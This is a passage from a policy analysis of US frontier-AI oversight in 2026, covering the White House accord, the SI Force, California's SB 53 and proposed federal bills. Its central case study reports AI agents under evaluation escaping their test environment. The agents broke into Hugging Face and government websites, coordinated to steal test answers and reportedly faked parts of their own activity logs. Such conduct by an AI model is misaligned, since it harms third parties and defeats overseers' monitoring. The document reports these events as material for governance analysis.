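Experts disagreed about whether the accord was a reasonable start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, and that innovation could also make models safer. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing," and said the consequences of incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only legal liability, regulation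 and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. According to the AP, companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

The signatories also treated the accord as provisional. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, told reporters that progress in AI had made an earlier House report on legislation obsolete and that agreement was hard to reach.

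A House discussion draft from June, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026," shows what codifying the accord might involve. According to EY, the draft runs to more than 250 pages and would require frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, publish transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The audit resembles the one in the accord, but companies could not lawfully refuse it. The draft was controversial because it would also override state laws on model development for three years.

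Most companies followed the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines without being legally required to, which offers some support for the voluntary approach. But the risk of that research later looked smaller than scientists had feared. The AI companies told the president that the risks were real when they signed their accord, and they were competing for very large sums of money. A developer that keeps its promise and delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A voluntary rule doesn't protect it from that, but a law would hold its American competitors to the same standard.

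### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September meeting, Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise." On October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, on social media. He did not say whether it was that committee, although the timing suggests a connection.

The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the FTC head President Trump's AI task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the group would coordinate the government's work so that the United States leads in AI, and would protect and improve American lives. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The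 News International, 2026) reported that he did not say what powers it would have.

The membership makes some sense. Clayton oversees the agencies that watch foreign AI programs, and Bessent's department has a leading role under the June order. The FTC has legal powers over companies that the others lack, and it has been investigating AI developers. Including it is also a change of emphasis. As Duball noticed, Trump left it out in September when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors.

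The SI Force's members are supposed to help American companies win a race and also protect the public from what those companies build, and these aims could conflict. The CDC and NIAID had similar conflicts between their roles in biology. The FTC chairman's position is particularly awkward because his agency may need to act against a company whose success the SI Force wants to promote. Such conflicts may be unavoidable in a coordinating group, which has to include people with different priorities, but they make the SI Force a poor substitute for an independent regulator.

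On October 15 the White House's AI task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The council will evaluate three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

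This is a wider range of risks than the June order covers. If the SI Force found that a model's knowledge of biology mattered as much as its hacking skills, it could recommend a second benchmark for the coverage decision. It could also clarify the relationship between CAISI and the NSA. But the SI Force is advisory, like the NSABB, and nothing reported so far gives it the power to compel a developer to follow its advice. To compel developers, it would have to persuade an agency to use an existing power or Congress to create a new one.

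The 120 days, counted from the October meeting, end on February 12, 2027. Trump also allowed 120 days for a replacement biology policy in May 2025, and his science office took more than 14 months. The SI Force has more senior members and is under more public pressure, so it may do better. But its task is harder, because it has to decide who should be responsible for an industry that no federal agency currently has the authority to license, whereas the biology officials were revising rules that had existed in some form since 2012.

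The table sets out the federal arrangements as of early December 2026, in the same form as the earlier table on biology.

| Body or instrument | Legal basis | Whom it binds | Who makes the coverage decision | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements (from 2024, expanded in May 2026) | Voluntary agreements with the Commerce Department | Developers that sign, on the terms they accept | The developer and CAISI, by agreement | No announced penalty |
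| TRAINS Taskforce | Interagency group that CAISI convenes | Nobody | None; it advises on CAISI's evaluations | None |
| Framework for covered frontier models (June 2026 order) | Executive order | Federal agencies; developers take part by choice | The NSA director, for models that developers bring forward | None for declining or for releasing a model |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (June 2026 order) | Executive order | Federal agencies; companies take part by choice | Not applicable | None for declining |
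| Computer crime laws (a priority under the June 2026 order) | Statutes | Everyone | Prosecutors and courts, after an offense | Criminal penalties |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary commitment, "morally binding" | No one legally; six companies signed | Each company, for its own models | No announced penalty |
| SI Force (October 2026) | Presidential announcement and a charter | No developer, under any power announced so far | None announced | None announced |

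## The July 2026 OpenAI break-in and who could act on it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI's models also gained unauthorized access to government websites in the United States and Australia.

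The 2011 bird flu papers tested what an advisory board could do about research that was already finished. The break-in tested AI oversight in a similar way, about six weeks after President Trump signed the June executive order on frontier models.

### Who noticed and who was told

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI named its own models as the source on July 21.

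In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two companies made contact. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff found the activity themselves after the FBI had been notified.

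OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May.

The first federal responses were mild. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "request a briefing." They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Mission Local reported that members of Congress also demanded key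 records from the company, with little success.

### What OpenAI had to report

OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to anyone. The most relevant law was California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe it poses an imminent threat of death or injury. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

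New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers an incident without such harm, but only if it meets all of these tests:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
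- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two tests were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* disagreed on the second test, reporting that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, and nothing suggests it was meant to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. The case for deception has also grown stronger since they wrote in July, because outside investigators later reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

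California officials still decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable for an incident like a stolen laptop, but less reasonable when an unreleased model attacks another company.

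A report might not have helped much anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. State officials may send them to the federal government after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. Federal officials could therefore learn about an incident from the state, but only if the developer had filed a report.

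SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty could have produced an early warning, since it does not depend on an incident or a release. But the summaries are confidential too, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used them to report the problems it saw in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

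State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor might have spotted weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill and that federal regulation would be better.

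### What METR could investigate

Much of what the public knows comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI research group. OpenAI announced on July 29 that it was working with both groups on an outside assessment of the models' behavior, and that the groups would publish their findings and the terms of their engagement.

Their report in late August described about 1,200 agents that had found a shared message board, some 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The report disclosed much more than SB 53 would have required of OpenAI.

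But the investigation's terms were narrow. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed problems in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures." A regulator would probably have examined those failures first.

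According to The Decoder, METR later said that a fuller investigation would involve asking whether particular training runs had caused the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

An investigation that a company invites also depends on employees who feel free to talk. Duball reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and that one of the three had been its contact for METR and Redwood. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." The three dispute that account, the Associated Press reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Outsiders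 cannot yet judge who is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Who could compel OpenAI to act

Several public bodies could demand information from OpenAI, but none had a ready-made power to make the company run its tests more safely or stop them. The table compares the main bodies.

| Body | Power to get records | Power over OpenAI's tests | What it did |
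|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Warrants and subpoenas in a criminal investigation | None directly | Received notice of the intrusion |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Can seek a binding order if it finds unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | Requests; congressional committees can also issue subpoenas | None | Asked for a briefing |
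| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives the reports that SB 53 requires | None | Said the incident fell below the threshold |
| California attorney general | Investigative subpoenas | Can ask a court for an order | Subpoenaed OpenAI, then sued |
| METR and Redwood Research | Only the access OpenAI agreed to give | None | Published a report |

Criminal law was a poor fit because federal computer crime law mainly punishes intentional intrusions, and OpenAI had told its models to hack within a test, not to attack another company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent." Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

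The agencies with the most technical knowledge had less power. CISA's directives do not bind OpenAI, and CAISI had no authority to order changes.

The June order would probably not have helped even if its testing framework, due on August 1, had been ready. The attack involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI described as an "internal-only research prototype" it had never intended to release. The prototype attacked another company while still in the research stage, and because no release was planned, the order's 30-day access period would never have applied to it.

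### The FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had started its investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could impose significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

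The FTC relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can allege unfairness even if a company misled nobody, but must then show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Neither kind of claim depends directly on whether a company should run a dangerous experiment.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta separately opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

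Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the lawsuit's two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

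The fines could be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. For illustration, if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count very differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The court order could matter more than the fines, because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

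Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

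### Did existing law work?

OpenAI took several steps without being ordered to. It deactivated the prototype, hired outside security advisers and tightened the isolation of its test environments. By September 30 it had sent notices to 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models. It also paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay to comply. The request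 came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Existing law arguably worked. The victim caught the intrusion and called law enforcement, the damage was limited, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. The FTC and California could investigate without waiting for a new statute. General laws can also cover dangers nobody predicted, which the 2012 list of pathogens could not. If the complaint is accurate, California's investigators also learned of dozens of incidents OpenAI had not made public. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

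But all of these responses came after the break-in. California issued its subpoena 11 weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure and sued after four months. In the meantime, OpenAI decided which experiments to stop and when to restart them. Unlike the NSABB in 2011, the authorities could compel a company to produce evidence, but they used that power to find out what had already gone wrong.

Using powers made for other purposes also gives companies a reason to say less about safety. The more a company promises the public, the more statements prosecutors can call deceptive. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information about incidents will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed breakouts, and other developers may have had breakouts they did not disclose. The nuisance claim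 avoids part of this problem by focusing on danger to the public, but a judge, rather than an agency with technical staff, would still decide what counts as adequate containment.

Existing law was therefore more useful for investigating the incident than for preventing it. Even the lawmakers behind the state rules turned to persuasion. On September 4, Wiener, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, who wrote his state's first AI safety bill, and a legislator from Illinois called on leading AI companies to establish a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They also wanted the companies to slow development, which no official can order under SB 53.

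## What legal authority would reach privately funded AI development

The FBI, the FTC and California could investigate OpenAI after the July break-in, but none could have made the company submit its prototype for testing beforehand. Frontier developers don't need federal grants, so a duty to test a model, or to stop using one, has to come from a law that applies to companies regardless of who funds their work. The president could try to impose that duty under an existing statute, or Congress could pass a new one.

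### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden first tried the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry to meet national defense needs. In October 2023, he signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the DPA to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company developing a sufficiently large AI model.

The order measured a model's size by the number of operations, or basic arithmetic steps, used to train it. A company had to report if it used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might still help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster's theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the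 general threshold in about 12 days, though real training runs take longer.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how their models had performed in safety tests.

The computing threshold made it unusually easy to decide which models were covered. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so nobody had to predict what the model might do, whereas NIAID staff had to make such predictions about viruses. But computing measures only a project's scale, and a model just under the threshold could be more dangerous than a clumsily trained one above it.

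Under the order, Commerce collected the reports, and NIST, one of its agencies, wrote the testing guidance. The Energy Department built tests for nuclear and biological risks, and Homeland Security assessed whether AI could help people make nuclear or biological weapons. The order gave none of them the power to delay a model if its report was alarming. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. By then, no court had decided whether the DPA could support such a reporting duty.

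### Can the president require vetting?

The question arose again in the spring of 2026, when the administration was considering a review system for new models. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law concluded that the president probably could not force developers to take part.

They considered three statutes. Two of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, they dismissed quickly, because using either to subject American companies to a review system would stretch the law further than courts would probably allow. They took the DPA more seriously and went through its main parts:

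- Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense.
- Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees.
- Title VII is a collection of supporting powers, including the power to gather information from companies about the industrial base.

Biden's reporting duty relied on the power to gather information. Ball and Frazier think Congress meant this power to be marginal, mainly for finding weak points in supply chains. In their view, making a company hand over a model has too little to do with a specific defense effort or a production problem.

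There is a reasonable case that Title VII's information power covers AI models. As Ball and Frazier describe it, the power includes inspecting a company's "books, records and properties," and a model is a company's property. Developers were also subject to Biden's reporting duty for more than a year, and no court overturned it. An administration that wanted to inspect a model with serious hacking abilities could argue that the country's defense industry depends on networks the model might attack, and a court might accept that. Even then, officials could only inspect the model. Title VII contains nothing like a power to stop its release, so Ball and Frazier seem to be right on that more important question.

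They proposed a voluntary period of two or three weeks in which CAISI would test a model before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical systems, it would tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's director could then determine that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, which would make an existing federal fund available to help hospitals, local governments and businesses find and fix weaknesses. None of this needed a new law. They expected developers to agree because no company wants to release a model it has kept from federal testers and then read that criminals are using it.

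Trump's June order took a similar voluntary approach four weeks later. Ball and Frazier acknowledged that the biggest uncertainty was whether developers would agree, and they told the companies that cooperating was the best way to avoid mandatory rules. By December, after the break-in, members of Congress had still proposed several sets of mandatory rules.

The White House has also started setting deadlines for its voluntary measures. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), its AI task force, the SI Force, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The deadline makes it easier to see which companies have kept the September accord's promise of outside audits.

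### Export controls and federal contracts

Export law applies to companies whether or not they receive federal funding. The Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national, much as Dutch officials required one for Fouchier's manuscript.

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, Commerce issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

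Commerce may since have used the same power against one company. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 letter from the department required Anthropic to get export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If the report is accurate, this would be a significant step, because Commerce can send such a letter without writing a general rule or waiting for Congress.

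Export controls would be an awkward way to regulate safety because a model can do a lot of damage without leaving the country. OpenAI's prototype attacked Hugging Face, an American company, from inside a test. The Commerce Department could put pressure on a developer that employs many foreign researchers, since sharing the weights with them may count as an export. But the developer's exposure would then depend on its employees' citizenship rather than on how dangerous its model was.

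Procurement conditions, such as buying only from developers that submit their models for testing, would work more like biology's grant conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a similar requirement in one framework would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity." If CAISI cannot keep up with new releases, agencies will have to waive the requirement or go without the newest models.

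### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Congress could avoid these problems because its power over interstate commerce allows it to regulate AI companies directly, as it regulated anyone holding a select agent. The most detailed attempt so far is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the two took the bill from the frontier-oversight part of their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

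The bill covers any company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order. It then adds duties as companies grow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

1. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the government.
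2. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it has.
3. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to judge whether the company is controlling its risks well enough.

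A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for the companies' frameworks.

Two details of the tiers could let dangerous work through. A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would stay there. And the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the law from eventually covering ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but better methods also let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. If someone built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would need Congress to change the law to cover it.

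The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. A company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ebright thought the P3CO framework should have explicitly required this comparison, but it is very hard to make. Gryphon could not calculate an absolute risk for a flu laboratory, and an IVO would have to weigh the chance of an unprecedented disaster against all the possible benefits of a general-purpose model.

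The bill's reporting rules improve on the state laws that OpenAI's break-in may not have triggered. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident, with no need to show injury or deception, so an escape from a test environment would very probably count. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

### How FRONTIER would halt a model

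The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. The 2014 research pause had no such rule, and it lasted 38 months. If a provisional order led directly to a final one, a developer would wait at most 135 days before the government had to justify the halt again. The developer could also demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to prove that the order was warranted, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

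Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day for each violation, or up to $3.65 billion over a year. Deliberate violations would also be a crime.

It is less clear when the secretary could use this power. The July break-in caused limited damage, far less than $1 billion. But the bill's standard is risk, so the secretary could have argued that a model that had just escaped and attacked another company might do far worse next. OpenAI could have replied that it had already deactivated the prototype. Both arguments are plausible, and under the bill the secretary would have to judge between them under time pressure.

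According to the summary, these orders would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If CAISI and the NSA disagreed, the commerce secretary would decide. But the summary lists no duty to consult the NSA or Homeland Security first, and those agencies may know things about an attack that Commerce does not. An IVO, however, would have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

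### MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but Trahan has said she is still talking to him. The same day, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act, and they later published a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on December 3.

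According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The three differ mainly in how much a developer has to do before anyone suspects a problem.

The revised FRONTIER Act would require the least, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That may describe how some developers now behave, but the June order rules out a licensing requirement. MONITOR would therefore turn any pressure companies now feel into a legal duty they could challenge in court.

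SAFE goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. Under that liability rule, Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI without proving that anyone meant to attack it.

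SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. These powers would let it forbid fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human supervision. No biology rule has limited how fast a field could advance, so there is little experience to draw on. It also isn't obvious what an inspector would measure. Benchmarks become less informative over time, and companies can choose which ones to report. Limits on computing are easier to check, but computing is a weaker measure of ability.

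The table compares the three bills. The FRONTIER entries follow the July text and summary and include the known change from the revision. A dash marks a point that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not settle.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Developers of advanced AI models | Developers of frontier models |
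| Who makes the coverage decision? | The developer, by applying thresholds in the law | – | – |
| Who tests? | The developer; licensed IVOs assess the largest companies' safeguards | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, in large developers' frameworks and risk reports, and in emergency orders | – | Yes, with testing before internal use |
| Who can halt a model, and on what showing? | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The government, by withholding approval; showing – | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
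| How does a halt end? | After 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable), or when the developer meets the stated conditions | – | – |
| What must other agencies do? | The attorney general enforces penalties; GAO reports yearly on the IVO market; no other agency may halt a model on the same grounds | – | – |
| What happens to state law? | July text: no new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports. Revision: stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
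| When do duties begin? | Key federal rules within 180 days; frameworks and audits after a year | – | Emergency orders almost immediately; most duties after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues argue that the 18-month wait is SAFE's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. FRONTIER's one-year wait has the same drawback to a lesser degree. Some delay is hard to avoid, because an agency has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them. SAFE's sponsors partly addressed the delay by making the emergency power available first. But a secretary with that power and no evaluators would have to rely on information from the companies, CAISI's voluntary tests and the news.

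### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. Politico published it in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under FRONTIER, the secretary could stop a model and then defend the decision at a hearing, whereas Anthropic's version would require officials to persuade a judge first, while the model was still running. This would protect a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, a reasonable concern when the president has strong views on particular companies. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours when the facts are simple, but the evidence about a misbehaving model probably wouldn't be simple.

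The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### Who should write the standards and do the testing?

Safety groups have objected most strongly to letting companies write their own rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Encode AI, and other organizations asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government and for compulsory, independent audits.

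FRONTIER's July text meets the second demand better than the first. Developers write their own frameworks, choose their own risk thresholds and promise to follow them. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could be strict, or they could just list the headings that every framework must contain. In that case, a company could comply fully with a weak framework, and its auditor would have to report that it had. SAFE avoids this because the government writes the standards.

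The argument for leaving details to companies and private assessors is that government is slow. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said in a collection of reactions published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." The 2012 list of 15 pathogens supports his point, since it left out coronaviruses for over a decade.

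The Foundation for American Innovation adds that IVOs would compete for business and that no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, but developers may want one known to be lenient. The bill tries to prevent leniency in three ways. The Under Secretary could license only organizations independent of the AI industry, GAO would report on their independence every year, and an IVO would lose its license if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards. The exception is when the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong incentive to report problems in writing, an incentive that local biosafety committees and P3CO-era program staff never had.

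These protections still depend on somebody discovering that a verified model was unsafe. That would be easy after a disaster, but until then a lenient IVO could keep verifying a satisfied customer's models for years, and the Under Secretary might not notice.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. Government testers would not depend on developers for business. Private auditors make sense for thousands of public companies, but with five developers, an independent verification organization (IVO) that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market.

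But the government would need many more skilled people. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and CAISI would hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it tested.

### Delay, secrecy and state laws

Companies worry that a review would delay their releases. A developer waiting for federal approval loses sales to competitors, possibly including Chinese ones, and may have to postpone security fixes that come with the new model. How serious this problem is depends on the type of rule. If CAISI ran short of staff under a voluntary system, some models would go untested. Under MONITOR's approval system, a shortage could keep every new American model off the market. A deadline for decisions would help, but Congress would then have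 to decide whether a model could be released if nobody had reviewed it in time.

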